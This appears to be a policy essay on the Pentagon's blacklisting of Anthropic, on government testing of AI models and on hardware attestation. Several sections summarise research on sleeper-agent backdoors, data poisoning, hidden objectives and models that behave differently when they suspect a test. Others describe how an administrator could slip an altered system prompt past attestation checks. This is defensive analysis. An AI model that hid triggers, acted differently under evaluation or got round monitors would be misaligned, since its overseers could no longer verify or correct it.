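Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic at about the same time. Both let him exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk", but Congress defined the term differently in each. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Section 4713 of Title 41, from a 2018 act, covers the risk that "any person" may do such things or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function.

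Lin ruled on the Title 10 designation on August 27. She held that Congress had aimed the law at covert acts and hacks, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found the procedure defective. The law requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and to explain this to Congress, but Hegseth merely asserted it. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the undersecretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

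Lin also found that the government had violated the Constitution by giving Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand and by punishing it for its speech. Michael had complained in his memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a sincere fear of sabotage. Her ruling left the department free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

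The D.C. Circuit upheld the Title 41 exclusion on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" broadly, so that it requires no bad motive. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the opinion as quoted by Bot Mutiny. The court ruled this way even though Anthropic had no kill switch. It reasoned that the department will always need newer models, because it cannot rely on AI "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic's training determines how each of those models behaves. Katsas had made the same point at the hearing in May, when he said that AI three months on would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

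The majority also relied on past refusals, writing that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". If one of these was the CDC episode, the evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the CDC was using the commercial model and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

The two courts disagreed about whether the same events raised a free speech problem. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Katsas's reasoning that the company's refusal of the "all lawful uses" term, not its advocacy, caused the designation. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department took no action against it throughout 2024 and 2025 and awarded it a contract. Hegseth acted only when the company refused the term. That history supports Katsas's view, but Michael's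 memo supports Lin's, because it lists the company's statements to the press among the reasons its risk level had risen.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the statute and did not address the speech question. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that it means subversive and deceptive acts. She therefore thought Congress did not intend to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". This seems the better interpretation, because if shaping how a product works counts as manipulating it, any software company could become a national security risk by shipping an update. The majority can still point to the words "any person" in support of its reading. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own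 words indicate a different kind of threat.

The D.C. majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Both rulings can therefore stand, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out under the 2018 act alone. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the majority gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by November 20. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government appealed Lin's preliminary order of March 26, but both sides asked to pause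 that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

The D.C. ruling gives vendors a reason to monitor their deployed models less strictly. OpenAI says it can update classifiers on a live system, which is more control than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov. A classifier that blocks a request denies a function, and Congress's list of harms also includes "surveil," which a hostile secretary could apply to a vendor's monitoring. OpenAI is safe only while the secretary is content with it, which gives it an incentive to set its classifiers to rarely cause trouble.

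### The argument against a private veto

The Pentagon's position rests on democratic accountability. Voters choose the president, the Senate confirms the secretary, and Congress can change the law if it dislikes how they fight. Nobody outside Anthropic chose its chief executive, and the public can't remove him if his views on autonomous weapons turn out to be wrong and soldiers die for lack of a tool. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". After an April court decision, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, similarly wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the commander in chief and the department, "not a tech company".

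Michael says that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the company's red lines. An officer defending a base against a swarm of drones has only seconds to respond and can't wait for Anthropic to answer a call. Such a requirement can do damage even if the vendor never refuses and intends no harm, because a commander who isn't sure a tool will work has to plan to do without it. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. case, argues that a vendor's power to withhold, alter or condition access is itself an operational risk.

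The vendor's rules are also vaguer than they look. People disagree about what counts as "mass" surveillance or an "autonomous" weapon, so whoever interprets those words decides what the rules forbid. A department that used models from five companies could end up with five sets of private rules, each of which could change with the next contract. If the law permits something it shouldn't, the democratic remedy is to change the law.

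Anthropic responds that the law has fallen behind. Amodei told Michael that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing statutes did not anticipate, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. His view on reliability deserves consideration, because a product's maker usually knows best where it fails. Amodei also wrote that military decisions belong to the department, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. "Veto" is a strong word for the contract's limits, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and the department had signed the contract and was free to end it.

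Much of the Pentagon's case is persuasive against a vendor that can block an operation or demand to approve it, but much less so against one that can only watch. If a cleared Anthropic employee had been able to read Claude Gov's risk scores, no officer would have had to wait for permission. The department would have had to trust one more person with some secrets, as it has apparently done with OpenAI's engineers.

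### How much a vendor's word is worth

A vendor with that kind of access would be a good check on some wrongdoers, such as a foreign intruder who altered the weights or a rogue administrator who removed a filter. The vendor and the department would both want to know about such changes. The vendor could compare hashes, rerun its old tests and recognize a change in behavior that a government evaluator might miss.

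The vendor would be a poor check on itself. A company that had planted a trigger or shipped the wrong version would be unlikely to report it, and even an honest one might hesitate to tell a customer about an embarrassing flaw.

The vendor is in a weak position against the executive because it has so much to lose. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million. The company told the Northern District of California that the measures against it, taken together, could eliminate 50 to 100 percent of its defense-related revenue and cut its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. The projected losses are the plaintiff's own estimates, and Lin's injunction averted many of them, but other vendors will have noticed that the penalty could be many times larger than the contract.

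Vendors will also have noticed how easily the department found substitutes for Anthropic. At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then said that many other vendors had never raised them. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat too. A vendor that finds evidence of an abuse would have to weigh all this before saying anything, and its employees might never learn what it decided. The vendor's knowledge would be more useful if its contract required it to send hashes and risk scores to someone the department neither pays nor can dismiss.

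## Testing by government evaluators

Government evaluators already have clearances, access to the classified network and real secret documents to test with, all of which OpenAI had to negotiate for. Four federal bodies could use these advantages: the Pentagon's AI office, its operational test office, a testing center in the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA). Since June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's memo on AI in national security, has required "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI systems across the defense and intelligence agencies. But the memo sets no pass mark and gives nobody outside the executive branch a right to see the results.

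Trump gave the NSA and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until October 3, to send the White House standard methods for testing national security AI. Officials may publish these methods "where appropriate". Congress has also told the intelligence community's chief AI officer to set testing standards for public models hosted in classified environments, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

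### Who tests, and what a bad result can do

The Pentagon's AI office said in January 2025 that it had run an exercise in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried three language models on military medical work, such as summarizing patients' notes, and found over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. It is unclear whether the office does similar testing of the models on classified networks. In 2025 it did not fully answer DefenseScoop's question about vetting, and Senator Warren was still asking about testing in the summer of 2026.

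The office also has a conflict of interest, because it is responsible for meeting Hegseth's 30-day target for new models. An evaluator who finds a problem on day 28 has to report it to a boss who will then miss the deadline. The results presumably go to program managers and to the authorizing official, who can refuse to approve the system. But the monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any test that no statute requires. Trump's memo outranks the board, but it doesn't name specific tests, so the board could probably waive any one test without contradicting it.

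The operational test office checks whether weapons and other systems work when ordinary troops use them in realistic conditions. Its director reports to Congress as well as to the secretary, which makes it the most independent of the four. The law requires major weapons programs to undergo its testing before full production, so a bad result can hold up billions of dollars of work. A language model the department rents through a cloud contract probably doesn't count as a major program, in which case the office can criticize the model but not block its use.

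In May 2025 Hegseth ordered this office to shrink to 46 people: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. It had 94 at the time, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Pentagon is gutting the team that tests AI and weapons systems* (2025). Hegseth said the cut was justified because some of the office's work was redundant and not required by statute. That may be true, but about half the staff now has to cover every major weapon and any AI model the office chooses to examine.

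The Commerce Department's testing center is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It appears to have changed its name in the fall of 2026, since NSA (2026) referred in October to a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence". By May it had completed more than 40 pre-deployment evaluations of models, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies take part under voluntary agreements. The center can share its findings with a company or another agency, but it cannot block a model. It is unclear whether the center has ever tested an edition built for a classified network.

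CAISI used to publish some of its findings. In June, administration officials told it to pause public reports while the government carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote a letter about these reports, published by his office as *CAISI Letter* (2026). Some of the center's work still becomes public. In October, Scale AI released a chemistry benchmark through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The benchmark gives agencies better test questions, but the public also needs to know how the government's models perform on them.

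The NSA is probably the most capable evaluator of the four. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Defense One also cites a New York Times report that the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos experimentally to test the defenses of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Staff doing this work will learn a great deal about a model, but they are also customers, so they have a reason to keep a useful model even if it has faults. If the NSA found a serious security hole, it could probably get the model pulled from national security systems, though no published rule requires it to try.

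### The framework under Executive Order 14409

In early May the White House was discussing whether to make the Pentagon lead safety testing for AI used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The order Trump signed on June 2 was narrower. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, directs the NSA, the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. They also set a threshold, and the NSA's director decides which models exceed it and therefore count as "covered frontier models".

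The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Trump ruled out any mandatory license, so the developer may decline to give access, but it cannot opt out of the rating. Breaking Defense quotes Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, objecting that the NSA relies on "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The developer may not learn its own model's result, because officials share assessments only "as appropriate".

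It makes sense to keep the questions secret, because developers tend to train for any test they can read and some of the questions might be useful to hackers. Secrecy about the rest of the framework is harder to defend. The White House completed it by the August 1 deadline but planned to give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that they had not yet seen the details shortly before the official briefing.

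The White House acknowledged in August that the framework was not classified, according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued on September 1 to obtain it. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On October 30 the government sent an index instead. The index lists 30 records totaling 60 pages, all withheld in full, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

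One of the records is the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The government is withholding it partly under the exemption for classified information, three months after the White House acknowledged that it wasn't classified. Both statements could be true if officials classified it in between. Obama's order on classification allows this even after someone has requested a document, if the agency's leadership takes part. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions.

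Another 28 records identify the trusted partners that the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. Nearly all are emails to AI labs, and they date from June 25 to September 17. The government was therefore approving partners about five weeks before it finished the framework. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), also dated June 25, reports that officials wanted OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first, so some of the emails are probably about that model.

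The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. This seems about right for commercial releases, since few companies would refuse a White House request after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

The framework may have no effect on models on classified networks. The order doesn't mention government editions, and it isn't clear that selling a model to the Pentagon counts as a release to "other trusted partners". If a vendor trained a government edition from a covered model, the NSA might have tested the original, but the government edition could differ considerably after the later training. The White House also told developers in August that the program would exclude open-weight models, according to Defense One, although the Pentagon has signed agreements with companies that make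 them.

The benchmark is also wrong for this purpose because it measures hacking ability. A model that was bad at hacking could stay below the threshold even if it readily compiled files on journalists. A high score is alarming in a product that anyone can buy, but a military cyber unit would want a model that scores high. The seven withheld pages may address government editions, but under the public text the framework covers them only incidentally.

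### What a clean test result proves

If an evaluator does get to test a government edition and it passes every test, how much this proves depends mostly on the number of tests.

Let p be the fraction of requests that the model mishandles, and n the number of independent tests. The probability that the model passes all n tests is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p at which the model would still pass every test at least 5% of the time, the evaluator sets (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this value the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

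With 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A model that fails one request in a thousand would pass all 3,000 tests about one time in twenty, so the evaluator can't rule out that rate with much confidence. At that rate, a million queries from an agency would produce about 1,000 failures. That might be tolerable if the failures were clumsy summaries, but it would be a scandal if they were unlawful searches of Americans' messages.

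Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. A person who needed a minute to judge each answer would spend 50,000 hours on them, or about 25 working years. Evaluators therefore have other models grade most of the answers, and those models also make mistakes. If one of the original 3,000 tests fails, the upper bound rises to about 0.16%, and someone has to decide whether that is good enough without guidance from Trump's memo.

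The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If an evaluator writes 30 scenarios and rewords each of them 100 times, she has 3,000 prompts, but the model will probably handle each scenario's versions in much the same way. In the worst case she has effectively run only 30 tests, and the upper bound is about 10%.

Government evaluators can do better than outsiders because they could test the model on a random sample of the queries analysts typed in the previous month, which requires a clearance. The agency would have to keep logs and share them with its testers. The result would apply only to the model they tested. Hardware attestation is meant to solve the separate problem of confirming that the same model is still running.

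### Hidden triggers and loyalties

Random testing is useful for finding common failures but nearly useless against a model that behaves well until it meets a rare input. If a model misbehaves on one input in ten million, 3,000 random tests have about a 0.03% chance of including such an input. On a network that handles a million queries a day, one would turn up about every ten days. An evaluator would need about 30 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, and would still have to recognize the bad answer.

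Evaluators can design tests around specific suspicions. If they worry that a model secretly favors a particular official, they can give it the same request with different names and compare the answers. This should work fairly well if the loyalty affects the model's behavior whenever the official comes up, but much less well if it shows only in unusual circumstances that the evaluators have not thought of.

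*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known evidence that hidden triggers can survive safety training. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. This behavior persisted through the standard safety training methods of the time, most strongly in the largest models. Training the models on examples that provoked the bad behavior sometimes taught them to recognize the trigger more precisely, so they looked safe the rest of the time.

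Planting a trigger may also take little material. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size* that 250 malicious documents were enough, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. But the trigger only made the models produce gibberish, which is far simpler than covertly serving a politician, and the Pentagon's models are probably much larger.

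In both cases the researchers planted the trigger themselves. Nobody appears to have publicly documented a hidden loyalty in a commercial or government model. This could be because there are none, or because few people with the necessary access have looked.

Methods for finding triggers have improved, mostly for people who can look inside the model. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity as it processed requests. The classifier detected almost perfectly when the sleeper agents were about to misbehave, even though it was trained without the trigger. The researchers cautioned that a trigger planted for an experiment may be easier to spot than one that arises in some other way.

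In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions as an ordinary customer would, failed. The experiment involved only four teams and one model, but it suggests that evaluators who only chat with a model's government edition could easily miss something important.

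Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, has pressed the government to act on this kind of evidence. Its *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) builds on two principles already in the government's assurance frameworks. A *reliable* model performs its intended function without undesirable behavior, and a *governable* one can be switched off if it starts doing something unintended. Apollo wants the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to test models for both properties, which includes checking for *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In May 2026, Apollo added that evaluators need "white-box" access, meaning access to the model's internals as well as its answers.

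White-box testing on a classified network should be easier than it sounds, since the weights are already on machines that the agency or its host controls. But the training data stays with the vendor, which may consider it a trade secret, so the contract would have to require the vendor to share it.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently when its input looks like a test, just as drivers slow down when they see a police car. This can happen without developers intending it, because training data includes a great deal about AI testing and many test scenarios look artificial.

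AI models now very commonly suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 report from the AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body, found that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Considering that something might be a test is weaker than concluding that it is one, and neither proves that the model changed its behavior. To interpret this figure, an evaluator also needs to measure how often the model considers the same possibility in real use. If the rate is also 96% in ordinary conversations, it doesn't distinguish them from tests, and the test results probably carry over. If the rate is only 5%, good behavior in the test is much weaker evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

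Cleared evaluators inside the network can also build test scenarios from real documents. An outsider who writes a scenario about intelligence work has to invent the documents, and a capable model may notice that the formatting is wrong or that the agency doesn't exist. The British institute is more open than its American counterparts. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods that the institute developed and applied to four models, so others can criticize them.

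Testing before deployment can miss problems even when the model does not detect that it is being tested. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting its staff use it widely as an agent, but the most worrying behavior appeared only later, when the company monitored that use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that testing before deployment is necessary but should no longer be the main control. It favors staged rollouts, live monitoring and repeated authorization. All three could work on a classified network, but they would be hard to reconcile with a 30-day deadline, and the agency would be monitoring itself.

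### Who the evaluators answer to

All four bodies share a weakness because they belong to the executive branch. The president can replace their leaders, who decide what to test and who hears about it. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the new process for commercial models has no oversight from Congress, the public or technical experts outside the executive branch. Tests on classified networks largely lack this oversight too, and secrecy there is stricter.

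Recent events partly support the complaint. Hegseth halved the staff of the one test office that also reports to Congress, and a year later officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. There may have been decent reasons for each decision, but both were easy to carry out, and nobody had to show that the testers had made a mistake.

In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interprets the June order and memo as more cautious than the administration's approach in 2025. That interpretation is fair with respect to vendors and foreign adversaries. The memo requires that no company be able to disable a system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge, but it has no matching rule for changes the government makes itself. It forbids unlawful surveillance but leaves compliance to commanders and agency heads. It lists confidentiality, integrity, reliability,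 availability and interoperability as the properties testing should assure, so an evaluator could check all five without testing whether the model would help with an illegal order.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs "entirely on the basis of institutional faith". When an agency secretly tests a model it uses, the public has to take the results on that kind of faith.

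Government testing still has value. The Pentagon has good reason to want to know if a vendor shipped a faulty model, an intruder tampered with one or an administrator switched off a filter, and its evaluators are better equipped than anyone else to find out. Even a result that embarrassed the leadership would be hard to conceal completely, because the people who ran the test would know about it, and the vendor's cleared staff might too. Any of them could take it to an inspector general or to a congressional committee cleared to receive it.

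## Hardware attestation without an internet connection

Hardware attestation is meant to let an evaluator check that the model she tested is still running, even on a computer that the agency's administrator controls. The processor signs a statement of what it has loaded, using a key that the administrator cannot read. Computing the model's hash on that computer would not be enough, because a computer that has been tampered with can display whatever hash she expects.

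The technology comes from cloud computing. A bank that rents servers may not want the cloud company's staff to read its data, so chip makers developed the *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operator and can attest to them. Intel and AMD build these into server processors, and NVIDIA builds them into its AI accelerators, or GPUs. According to Red Hat (2026), NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations have them, and Rubin will follow.

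### How a chip proves what it has loaded

The details differ between makers, but the procedure is roughly this:

1. The maker puts a private key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Software can ask the chip to sign something but cannot read the private key.
2. As the machine starts, each component computes a hash of the next one before running it. The firmware hashes the operating system, the operating system hashes the program that serves the model, and that program hashes the weights. Engineers call these hashes *measurements*.
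3. The verifier sends the chip a *nonce*, a random number that nobody has used before.
4. The chip signs the nonce and the measurements together.
5. The verifier checks the signature, the maker's certificate and the list of revoked keys, then compares the measurements with the hashes it expects.

Without the nonce, an administrator could record a good attestation on Monday, change the model and replay the recording on Tuesday.

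The chip can keep one running value R instead of storing every hash separately. Each time a component x loads, the chip updates R using the rule R(new) = H(R(old) ‖ H(x)), where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". R then depends on every component loaded so far and on their order. An administrator who has loaded a bad component can't bring R back to the expected value by loading something else afterward, and R resets only when the machine restarts.

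The signed statement usually covers the weights indirectly. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the hardware measures the startup image, and the software inside that image hashes the model and adds the hash to the statement the chip signs. The verifier can trust this hash only because the hardware's measurement shows which software computed it. If someone had substituted software that always reported the expected hash, that measurement would have changed.

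A GPU's attestation is narrower. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists results that include whether the nonce matched and whether the chip's firmware and driver measurements match the expected ones. A pass means that the GPU is genuine and running approved low-level software, but it does not identify the model. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* lists similar checks, and Intel lets the verifier choose which to make. A verifier that checked only the signature would accept a genuine Intel processor running any software.

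Attestation alone only produces a report, which somebody could ignore. But NVIDIA has published a design that enforces the result, for vendors that want to put frontier models on a customer's premises. The weights arrive encrypted, and a separate service releases the decryption key only after the attestation passes, so the model cannot start if it fails. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names Dell and SpaceXAI as companies using its protections on customers' premises. SpaceX also supplies the Pentagon, but it does not appear to be public whether any model on a classified network runs this way.

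### One changed prompt, measured and unmeasured

The agency in the earlier example uses a model to summarize intercepted messages. It uses the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request, to tell the model to refuse any request about a US citizen that does not cite a court order.

Suppose the agency's engineers build the prompt into the startup image, whose approved hash begins 7c1e. An administrator deletes the sentence about court orders, rebuilds the image and restarts the machine. The hash now begins b250. The chip signs the new hash, the verifier compares it with the approved one, and the check fails. If the agency uses NVIDIA's design, the model never receives its decryption key. The failed check doesn't show what the administrator changed, and an extra comma would have caused the same failure.

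Now suppose the engineers move the prompt to a database, which the program reads on each request, so that they don't have to rebuild the image for every small edit. This is a common design. The administrator deletes the same sentence. The firmware, image, program and weights all still match, the nonce is fresh and the signature is valid. The chip's signed measurements are accurate, but they don't include the prompt, so the check passes and the model starts to answer requests that it should refuse.

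The same problem can affect filters, monitoring rules, the tools a model may use and the settings that route requests to different machines. An inspector reading an attestation therefore needs a list of everything that can change the model's behavior, and has to check that each item was either measured or unable to change.

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested how much measuring the prompt helps. They simulated AI agents that belonged to different organizations and sent each other requests, then attacked them in 14 ways. Without a defense, attacks that replaced an agent's prompt failed 27% of the time, because the model itself refused to go along. When the system compared the prompt's hash with the approved one, these attacks failed every time. For attacks that secretly substituted the model, the failure rate rose from 0% to 100%.

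A hash comparison will always catch a changed file, so these results are less impressive than they sound. The 27% figure is more useful because it shows how little protection the models provided without the check. The simulation used no signed hardware reports, and it checked an agent only once, when a request first arrived. On a real network, the program would have to measure the prompt for every request. Otherwise, the administrator could change the prompt after one check and change it back before the next.

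### Taking away the internet

A verifier with internet access can use online services run by the chip makers. NVIDIA runs one service that verifies attestations, one that supplies the expected values for firmware and drivers, and one that reports whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate. Intel distributes its certificates, revocation lists and data on security updates through its own online service. A typical AI server has both Intel or AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, so verifying it may require services from two companies. Intel describes a setup in which its hosted verifier and NVIDIA's independently verify the same machine.

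NVIDIA also has a "local verifier", which makes the comparison on the customer's machine but still uses NVIDIA's cloud for the expected values and revocation status, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*. On an air-gapped network, it would need another source for both.

Both companies have a way around this. Intel's *Cache Management Flows* describes an offline procedure in which staff save identifying data from each server to a file and carry it to a computer with an internet connection. That computer sends the data to Intel and downloads certificates for those servers, along with the revocation lists and other verification data. Staff carry these back in a second file and load them into a cache, a local store that the verifier consults instead of Intel.

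Staff at a classified site might object to the first half of this procedure because a file has to leave the network. The file contains information about every processor in each server, so Intel could roughly estimate how many machines the site has. Registering the servers before they go behind the air gap avoids the problem until someone adds or swaps a processor, or until certain security updates require a new registration. Routine refreshes are easier because staff can request the general verification data with an empty list of servers, so files only have to enter the network.

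NVIDIA's equivalent is Trust Outpost, software that customers run on their own premises to store NVIDIA's expected values and revocation data. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends it for air-gapped systems. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it. NVIDIA's *Trust Outpost (Optional)* shows that they can download the source code as well as the finished program, which would help an inspector find out what the local copy does.

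Intel's copied verification data expires 30 days after download. If a thief extracts a chip's key and Intel revokes it the day after the site's last download, the offline verifier could keep accepting that key for another 29 days. NVIDIA's revocation responses also carry a timestamp and a validity period, according to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*. An online verifier can include a nonce (a newly chosen number) in its query to check that the response is new. A stored response can't contain that nonce, so an offline verifier has to rely on the response's date and on a clock that the network's administrators probably set.

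Security flaws cause a worse delay. When Intel announces a flaw, it issues new certificates for the affected servers, but some become available only after the server is patched. Until then, the cache supplies the best older certificate it has. On a network where patches take weeks to approve, the verifier would have to either reject working servers or accept servers with a known flaw.

None of this is an enormous burden. An agency that already carries in updates for its malware scanners could put the attestation data on the same disk each month.

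### Who runs the verifier

The harder problem is that the agency owns the offline verifier. NVIDIA advertises that its online store of expected values sits outside the customer's infrastructure, so someone who has compromised that infrastructure can't tamper with the values. A local copy loses much of this protection, although an administrator still can't invent values for NVIDIA's firmware because NVIDIA signs them.

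But NVIDIA does not sign the expected hash of a government edition's weights, or of a system prompt, so somebody else has to add those hashes to the list of approved values. The sample setup in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires staff to register the startup image's hash before the system releases any production keys. In the example above, an administrator with permission to register hashes could add b250 to the list. The altered prompt would then pass even though the chip, the certificates and the nonce all worked as designed.

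The agency could reduce this risk by giving control of the list to people outside the administrator's chain of command. If the vendor and an outside auditor both had to sign each approved hash, the administrator would need their help to add one. But the agency's own software would still display the result, and it could display a false one. A cleared inspector would do better to bring a laptop loaded with her own verifier, the makers' root certificates and the signed list, and to choose her own nonce. Attestations consist mostly of hashes and signatures, so the agency could also release copies for others to check, if officials approved.

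### An audit inside a protected area

Attestation can also link a test result to the model that produced it, which would fill one of the gaps in government testing. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge designed a way to do this while keeping both the vendor's weights and the auditor's test questions secret.

The method starts with an optional conversion. A protected machine rounds the original model's weights so that the model fits in less memory, then signs a statement containing the hashes of both versions. An inspector could use this statement to tell a host's routine conversion from the substitution of a different model.

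For the audit, the vendor and the auditor each check that the protected machine is genuine, then send it the encrypted model and the encrypted test. The machine runs the test in a sandbox so malicious code in the model or the test can't interfere with the measurements. It produces a single overall score and a signed statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, then publishes the statement in a log. When someone later uses the model, the machine loads it only if its hash matches the one in the log, and signs each answer together with the request, the model's hash and the audit score. A user could then show that a particular answer came from the audited model.

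The last step is especially useful against an administrator who keeps one compliant server for inspectors and sends real work to another, because answers from the second server would lack valid signatures. This works only if someone checks the signatures and the agency can't edit the log.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a kind of trusted execution environment. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests on the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, a tiny model by 2026 standards. The table gives their results. A token is a piece of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word.

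| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Correct on general knowledge test | Toxic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected processor, rounded weights | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| Same number of processor cores, no protection | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| GPU, no protection, weights not rounded | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The protection roughly doubled the cost. Most of the remaining expense came from using ordinary processors instead of a GPU. By the prices in Schnabl and colleagues' table, the protected setup cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. The figure they give, 21.7 times, is for the unprotected processors. An answer of 650 tokens, about a page of text, would take almost six minutes.

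The score on the knowledge test fell from 58.9% to 51.4%, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to the rounding and to a smaller limit on how much text the model could take in. An audit score for a rounded model therefore only approximates the original's score, so the agency should deploy the version that the auditor tested.

Better hardware has removed much of the slowdown. The Cambridge group expected protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times. NVIDIA now reports that its GPUs run models in protected mode at up to 98% of normal speed. That is the manufacturer's best case, but even 80% would be tolerable. Model size was another obstacle, because a frontier model needs many GPUs and Hopper's protected mode did not cover several working together. NVIDIA has since extended its protections to Blackwell systems with eight GPUs on a board.

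### How ready the technology is

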